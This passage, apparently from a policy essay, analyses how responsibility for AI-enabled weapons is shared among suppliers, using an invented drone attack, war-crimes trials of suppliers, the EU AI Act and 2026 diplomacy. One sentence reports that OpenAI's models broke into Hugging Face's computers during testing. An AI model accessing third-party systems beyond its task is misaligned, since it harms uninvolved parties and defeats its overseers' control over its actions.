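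Collins also explains why assigning responsibility by capacity can be unfair. In one example, five teenagers are moving a bookcase when Tim, who is chatting, loses his grip and the bookcase breaks a child's foot. If the friends divide the medical bill by ability to pay, Dawn, who was careful, pays for Tim's mistake, and Tim has less reason to be careful next time. Similarly, a company that built good tools for detecting misuse might acquire duties that a careless competitor avoided.

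*Benefit*, or what a supplier gains, is a reasonable ground for sharing the cost of precautions or repair, but a poor one for blame. It seems fair that those who profit from a trade should help pay for its risks. But profiting from a trade is different from profiting from the harm. A drone maker earns the same amount from a sale whether the customer films a wedding or attacks people, and bad publicity after an attack may cost it money.

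Collins argues that the importance of each ground for a duty depends on the case, and that several weak grounds can together create a duty. She proposes that a group divide the cost of a duty among the grounds by their importance, then divide each part among the members to whom that ground applies. If wrongdoing matters twice as much as capacity, two-thirds of the cost goes to those who did wrong, in proportion to their fault, and one-third goes to members according to their capacity. Collins designed this method for groups that make decisions together, especially states, so applying it to unrelated suppliers is questionable.

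### An invented drone attack

Suppose an armed group flies a drone into a market and kills nine civilians. The airframe came from an ordinary shop, and the group replaced the manufacturer's software, including its no-fly zones, with autopilot code that volunteers wrote for hobbyists and farmers. A small onboard computer finds people with a vision model that a company published for general use. The group downloaded the model from a public hosting site, then retrained it for six hours on eight chips rented through an account in the name of a fake survey firm.

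None of the suppliers knew about the plan. At $3 per chip per hour, the compute provider earned $144.

| | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Capacity to prevent harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group | Planned and carried out the attack | Full | Full | Could have called it off | Its own military or political aims |
| Autopilot volunteers | Large: the drone needed an autopilot | Some users arm drones | None after publication | Very little | No income |
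| Model company | Large: the model found the victims | General risks, plus its own test results | Until release | Some: it could have tested more or withheld the model | Reputation and later sales |
| Hosting platform | Small: it delivered a file | Very little | Over its own copy | Little, if other sites had copies | Very little from one download |
| Compute provider | Moderate: its chips adapted the model | A false name and the hours of use | Throughout the six hours | Some, if it had checked the name | $144 |
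| Airframe maker | Large: it made the aircraft | Earlier attacks with similar drones | Lost when the group replaced the software | Little after the sale | Profit on one drone |

The armed group deserves the blame for the deaths on any reasonable view. How much responsibility the suppliers bear depends on the grounds used to assign it. The volunteers rank near the top by contribution but at or near the bottom by control and benefit. The compute provider is the only supplier that dealt with the group while it was building the weapon and could have stopped its own part of the work. But its contribution was easy to replace, because a gaming computer a quarter as fast as one of the rented chips could have done the same retraining in eight days.

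On these facts, no supplier seems to deserve blame for the killings. Following Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly, one could still criticise the provider for opening an account without checking that the survey firm existed. The model company could deserve similar criticism if it published the model without considering how well the model would pick out people from the air. These would be failures in the suppliers' roles even if the customer had turned out to be a farmer.

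Knowledge of a particular plan should count for more than the size of a contribution, because a contributor who knows about the plan is choosing to help with it, not just creating a general risk. If one of the volunteers had explained on a forum how to make the drone dive at a crowd, knowing why the questioner wanted to do it, that volunteer would share the blame despite earning nothing. The provider would also share the blame if it had kept the account open after a police warning.

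Repair raises a different difficulty, because the wrongdoer may refuse to pay. Suppose the victims' families need $900,000, and wrongdoing counts twice as much as capacity, which here means the ability to pay. Collins's method assigns $600,000 to wrongdoing and $300,000 to capacity. All the blame for the deaths belongs to the armed group, which will not pay, so the families are $600,000 short. Collins discusses a similar shortfall when a state owes compensation for a wrong that none of its living members committed. She suggests that other grounds, such as benefit, can sometimes make up the difference.

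The four commercial suppliers might then have to pay the whole $900,000 for an attack they did not plan, which seems excessive when one of them earned $144. A fund that all such firms paid into would be fairer, because each would pay for the general risk of its trade and no single attack would ruin any of them. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Neither benefit nor ability to pay gives the volunteers a strong reason to contribute.

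### Standards for open-source authors

Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source developers should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else. He worked as a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models. He supports openness in principle but objects to developers who use it to excuse copyright infringement, privacy violations or negligence. He also thinks supporters of open models give too little weight to the risk of deliberate misuse.

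Atkinson would make one exception, for scientific research that meets four conditions. The institution must be a non-profit, and its main purpose must be research rather than product development. Anything it releases must carry a licence that bars commercial use and requires others to share their versions on the same terms. Access must be limited to verified researchers. A volunteer project such as ArduPilot would not qualify, because its licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose.

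The usual defence of volunteer developers is that they have neither control over their users nor income to pay for precautions. The lack of income distinguishes them from companies more than the lack of control does. Meta cannot recall published weights either, but it can pay specialists to test a model for months before publication, and a hobbyist cannot. Income is therefore relevant to what people can reasonably demand of a developer. One of Widder and Nafus's participants similarly said that big companies with lots of resources should answer for the unintended effects of what they create.

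A lack of money does not excuse every release. Retraining can be cheap enough for a hobbyist to remove a model's safeguards. If that model could help someone make a nerve agent, publishing it would be as dangerous as if a large company had done so. Anyone who has good reason to suspect that a model is this dangerous, but cannot afford to find out, should not publish it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to if "the same standard" means reasonable care rather than the same list of procedures. Reasonable care might require little more from the developers of a farming autopilot than refusing to help people who say they want to hurt someone, but it would require serious testing of a powerful general model, whoever publishes it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) similarly suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when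 they allocate responsibility. This rule would still be harder on volunteers than on companies, which can hire someone to work out what reasonable care requires.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

Each supplier in the drone case could say that the group would have found another autopilot, model, website, data centre or airframe. Politicians often defend arms sales in the same way. Christensen writes in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond made a version of this argument, and that the then Prince Charles allegedly did too.

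The claim is sometimes false. A substitute may arrive months later, cost more or work less well, as the comparisons of open and closed models showed. If retraining at home would have taken the group eight more days, the provider's service still saved it eight days, during which the police might have found the workshop.

Thompson objects that the claim excuses too much even when it is true. If the first supplier is innocent because a second would have stepped in, the second can say the same about a third. Nobody would then be responsible for supplying the parts used to kill the nine people in the market. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without any other sufficient cause present. The same reasoning explains why each of the mayor's two assassins is guilty.

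This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that only consequences matter, a view that Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) attribute to the philosopher Jonathan Glover. One example in the notes is a job in a chemical-weapons laboratory that another scientist will take if the first declines. If the same weapons will be made either way, a consequentialist may see no reason to refuse, unless the replacement would work more slowly or the refusal would encourage others to refuse.

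In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen argues that arms sales often leave victims worse off even when the regime could have bought the same weapons elsewhere, because a sale can do harm through what it expresses. His argument is most convincing when a government knowingly arms an oppressor. It hardly applies to volunteers who publish code for everyone, since they express nothing about any particular user.

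The excuse that a competitor would have supplied the same thing therefore matters more for some kinds of responsibility than for others. It is a good reason for a government not to spend much effort restricting something available everywhere, and it weakens a supplier's duty to refuse when refusing would be costly and achieve nothing. It does not excuse a supplier that knew about the attack and helped anyway. For the suppliers in the invented case, not knowing about the plan is a much better defence than having competitors.

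## Legal duties on states and companies, and proposals to extend them

Judges who have tried suppliers for helping with war crimes have also looked mainly at what the suppliers knew. Such trials are rare because most international law applies to states. A state may be responsible for a private party's act if the act counts as the state's own or if the state did too little to prevent it.

### When a private act counts as a state's

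The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for when conduct counts as an act of a state in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Whatever soldiers, police and other officials do in their official role counts. So does the work of a company that exercises public powers under the law, such as a firm that runs a prison. Anyone else's conduct counts only if they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

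An American air strike is an act of the United States even if a private company built the AI model that helped to plan it. Owning a company does not make a state responsible for everything the company does. Israel, for example, owns IAI, but its responsibility for a sale of Harpy would rest mainly on the export licence, because granting a licence is an act of the state.

Courts interpret "control" narrowly. In the 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the Contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the rebels' abuses were not American acts, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. But the court held that arming and training the rebels was itself unlawful. A criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test, "overall control"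 of an organised group. The ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility in 2007.

A court would need evidence that officials directed a particular transfer before holding a government responsible for it. A government is therefore unlikely to be legally responsible for all of an AI company's sales just because it funds the company or, like China, has broad powers to command its companies. These rules are better suited to cases where a government uses a company as cover than to the ordinary commercial spread of AI.

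### A state's duty of due diligence

A state can also be responsible for harm it did not order. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Under this ruling, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

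The 2007 judgment concerned the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia. The ICJ found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed to prevent it. A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, and the court expected more of states with more influence over the killers. Serbia could not excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. The same reasoning counters a government's claim that another country would have supplied the weapon anyway. But the court was applying the Genocide Convention, and it said it was not setting a rule for every duty of prevention.

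Governments disagree about whether such a general duty covers harm done through computers. In 2015, a UN expert group recommended that states not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology, but it listed this as a voluntary norm.

If the duty does apply, it suits rented computing and hosted access better than published models. If American officials learned that a militia was renting chips in Virginia to train targeting software and did nothing, the United States would be in much the same position as Albania. A government that lets a company publish a general model usually does not know of any particular attack, and it cannot retrieve the files if it learns of one later. International law also lets each state choose its own precautions, so the duty does not clearly require customer checks or tests of new models.

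The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, prohibits its parties from authorising a transfer if they know the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It covers conventional arms and their parts and ammunition, so it could apply to an armed drone, but hardly to a language model. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

### Two trials of suppliers

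In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that distributed the cyanide-based pesticide Zyklon B. The SS used the gas to kill most of the 1.1 million people who died at Auschwitz. Armies and camps also used Zyklon B lawfully to fumigate clothes and barracks, so a sale to the SS did not prove a crime.

The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. The decisive question was whether the accused knew. A former employee testified that he had seen a travel report in which the owner, Bruno Tesch, described advising officials to kill people with the gas. The report was never found. There was no such direct evidence against Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, but he ran the firm while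 Tesch travelled, which was up to 200 days a year. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

The court acquitted the third defendant, a technician named Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised that knowledge alone could not make Drosihn guilty if he had no power to influence or stop the deliveries.

An American tribunal at Nuremberg demanded more of prosecutors in 1948. The chemical company IG Farben partly owned Degesch, the firm behind Zyklon B, and prosecutors accused IG Farben's directors of complicity in the gassings. The tribunal accepted that large shipments of Zyklon B had gone to concentration camps. But it held that a director could have known this without knowing about the murders, and it acquitted the directors on that charge.

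Frans van Anraat was a Dutch trader who sold Iraq over a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Manufacturers use this chemical in inks and textiles, but it is a direct precursor of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and its own Kurdish citizens. The Dutch courts rejected van Anraat's claim that he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry, citing the quantities, his efforts to hide the destination and what he knew of Iraq's war. In 2005 the District Court of The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and after two appeals his sentence was 16 and a half years.

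Under Dutch law, prosecutors could rely on "conditional intent", which means knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result. They did not have to prove that van Anraat wanted anyone to die or knew where and when Iraq would use the gas. But he was acquitted of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a group.

The International Criminal Court may require more than knowledge of the crime. Its statute covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and lawyers dispute whether a seller who knows about the crime but only wants the money has that purpose. The court can also try only individuals, not companies.

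### Whether prosecutors could prove an AI company's knowledge

Van Anraat had one customer, a government at war that was already using chemical weapons. A developer that publishes a model may have millions of users and can foresee only that some of them will do harm. This is much weaker knowledge, and it probably would not meet even the Dutch test unless the developer had learned that a particular group was turning the model into a weapon and then helped that group.

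A company that offers hosted access is more exposed to liability because it can read users' requests. Anthropic, for example, banned the rocket engineers in Yemen after it detected them. If a company's managers understood what such a group was building and kept the account open, their position would be much closer to Tesch's. The company's liability is less clear if an automated filter flags a conversation but nobody reads the alert. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has detected.

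The IG Farben acquittals somewhat favour compute providers, since the number of chips a customer rents is even weaker evidence of the customer's purpose than a shipment of poison gas was. An American precedent, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), also helps them. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group. The companies knew that Islamic State used their services, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no special connection to the attack. A provider whose engineers helped a militia adapt a model would find it harder to rely on that decision.

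American criminal law is stricter about known terrorist groups. Anyone who knowingly gives a designated organisation "material support", including services and expert advice, commits a crime even without knowing of any planned attack. In 2022 the French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support Islamic State and another armed group and agreed to pay about $778 million. It had paid the groups to keep its factory in Syria running. An AI company that knowingly served such a group could face the same charge, though one deceived by a false name would have a good defence.

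Liability that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason not to monitor their users. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to investigate, as the American chip rule of November 2026 does for some data centres. A company that skips the required check then breaks the law even if nobody can prove what it knew.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties directly on companies, but it excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by private firms or ministries. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

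The Act covers an image-recognition system that a company sells to both farmers and an army, but not a separate version made only for the army. A company can therefore avoid the rules by selling only to military customers, who are the most likely to use its product in a weapon.

The Act comes closest to non-proliferation in its rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the threshold in the 2025 American control on model weights. The developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the preamble, these risks include making it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

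Publishing the weights does not remove those duties. But under the open-source exception, developers of smaller models need not prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights and certain technical information under a free licence. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, though neither would help much against weapons.

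| Supplier | What the AI Act requires that could limit the spread of weapons |
|---|---|
| Integrator that sells only to armed forces | Nothing |
| Developer of a general model above 10²⁵ operations, open or closed | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Publisher of a smaller open general model | Almost nothing |
| Volunteers who publish a drone autopilot | Nothing in most cases |
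| Compute provider or hosting platform | Nothing in that role |

The Act also divides duties along the supply chain for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. These rules do not apply yet. When they do, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk will take over the main duties from the original supplier. That supplier will have to give the company information, unless it clearly ruled out such a change. Firms that sell components will need written agreements with the maker of the finished system, but people who publish components under a free licence will not, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

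This arrangement fails when the new purpose is a weapon. If a defence firm turns a crop-monitoring system into targeting software for an army, the military exclusion covers its version. The original supplier then has no further duties under the Act for that version, and the defence firm takes on none.

In the hypothetical attack on the market, the Act would have required very little of anyone. The vision model only recognised objects, so it probably would not count as general-purpose. EU export law covers some of what the Act does not. An exporter needs permission to send even an unlisted item abroad if it knows the item is meant for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. Like the criminal cases, this rule depends on knowledge.

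### Five ways to extend the duties

Proposals to close these gaps differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance and what happens to those who refuse.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who verifies | What happens to a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution modelled on 1540 | All states, which must pass laws for their firms | A committee that reads states' reports | Nothing automatic, though the Security Council could impose sanctions |
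| Inspections modelled on the chemical industry's | States that join, and firms through national law | International inspectors | A firm faces penalties at home; a state that stays out may lose some trade |
| Treaty on AI chips | States that join, and firms that want chips | National regulators and an international agency | No advanced chips |
| Licensing of developers | Firms within one country's reach | A national regulator | No permission to train or release a model |
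| Liability to third parties | Developers whose models cause harm | Courts, after the harm | Court-ordered damages |

A resolution modelled on 1540 would reach the most countries, because the Security Council can bind all UN members without asking each one to ratify a treaty. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and the United States probably would. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that President Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November 2026, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety.

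A narrower option is for governments to add dangerous biological models to their national control lists, which would not require a new vote. Resolution 1540 already requires controls on technology that could help produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a treaty or a country's own control list includes it, so it would cover the models a state listed.

Inspections would provide better evidence than states' own reports. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines 28 ways an international body could check a ban on some kinds of AI research. His aim is to prevent superintelligence, but several of the methods would also help keep weapons from new users. They include rewards and protection for whistleblowers, AI systems that search a company's code for banned work, and full-time auditors inside companies, similar to the resident government inspectors that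 American nuclear power plants have had since 1978.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher notes that nobody has ever used this right. Governments might be even more reluctant to use it against a leading AI company, since inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets.

Small projects would be the hardest to find. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that size. Inspectors could check the security and customer records of a declared laboratory, but an armed group adapting a downloaded model in a flat would probably escape notice.

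It is also harder to say what an AI inspector should measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. The paper argues that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on all sides would accept. It says AI arms control may be premature and suggests openness about military research as a first step. But checking whether a company verified a customer's identity needs no technical breakthrough, so this objection applies more to limits on what models can do than to duties on suppliers.

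*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. A registry would give each chip an identity, and auditors would check where the chips were. Auditors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that failed to answer in time could be in use for an undeclared training run.

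Belfield argues that the AI chip supply chain is even easier to control than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has six to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in AI chip production have one to three. Threatening to cut off chips would put strong pressure on a country that imports them all, but less on China, which makes some of its own.

The plan also assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need enormous computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed this. The larger weakness for limiting the spread of weapons is that a group needs very few chips to run or adapt a model somebody else has trained. The treaty would therefore have to regulate the publication of models as well as their training.

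Within one country, a licensing regulator could stop publication of a dangerous model before anyone had downloaded it, which a court or inspector arriving afterwards could not do. In Belfield's scheme, developers would at first have to notify the government before training a very large model. Later they would need approval to begin training, and again to release the model. A company that refused to comply could not assemble enough chips. In the United States, licensing would have to satisfy the free-speech rules that apply to prior restraints.

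*The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI news site Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

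All three bills would give the government a clearer legal basis for blocking a model than the Commerce Department had when it ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners in June. However, they address powerful models, so they might not affect a company that adapted a small vision model for drones.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. This seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into a third party's computers while doing another task, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face during testing. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because a model that finds people for an armed group to kill has done what its user intended. The victims' families might therefore have no claim under this part of the draft.

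The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, requires software makers to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if they were not careless. It exempts free software supplied outside a business. The families of European victims would still have to show that the vision model was defective, and its developer could reply that it recognised people as it should.

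Under liability rules, officials need not foresee every danger, because the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to look for dangers themselves. But liability works only against suppliers whom victims can identify, sue and collect from. It could suit a large American developer, and would do little about an anonymous programmer or a company in a country whose courts would not enforce the judgment. It is also a poor substitute for a licence when a weapon could kill thousands, because it applies only after the attack.

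### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is unusual because governments and companies signed the same text. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and described the statement as still open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

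Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face appear on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", which excludes weights that others have already downloaded. For open models, they only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of openness.

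The declaration affirms that everyone in the AI industry has responsibilities "based on their role", but it lists specific commitments only for developers and policymakers. Hugging Face made no specific commitments as a hosting platform when it signed, and Microsoft made none as a compute provider. The text mentions the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not autonomous weapons or sales to armed forces.

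Under the Paris Call, companies take on political commitments but no new legal duties. It sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak. The commitments could still matter if legislators copied them into law, or if a customer or investor relied on them and later sued. The governments recognise a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

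Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wants to take international rules on AI to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still a proposal and binds nobody. Disclosure and independent checks would fall mostly on companies, but governments would have to put them into national law before they became binding on companies. If Britain can persuade the United States and China, both G20 members, to agree, the compact could cover the main developers that the Paris Call missed.

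In September, American and Chinese officials agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that they also created a regular "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Their September agreement did not include the protocol on terrorists' access to advanced models that the US Treasury secretary had announced in May. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

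None of this gives companies duties. An incident channel could help after an armed group misused a model, since one government could, for instance, warn the other about the accounts involved. But the channel would depend on companies, because the developer or compute provider would usually notice the misuse first. Unless national law requires them to report what they find, the two governments may have little to tell each other. A protocol on terrorists' access would require more, since somebody would have to decide which models to restrict and which customers to refuse. The two countries also disagree about publishing weights, and downloading published weights is the easiest way for a terrorist group to get a model.

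Diplomats have worked longest on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

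On 21 November the convention's 128 parties instead gave their expert group two years to draft an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

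The decision gives companies no duties, and even a binding protocol would apply to them only through national law. But the experts have a useful model in the same convention's 1996 protocol on landmines, which requires states to prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. It also forbids them to transfer mines to anyone except a state or an authorised state agency. A similar clause on autonomous weapons would require governments to stop their arms makers from supplying armed groups. The clause would be much harder to apply to software, because the drafters would have to say when an autopilot or a vision model becomes part of a weapon.
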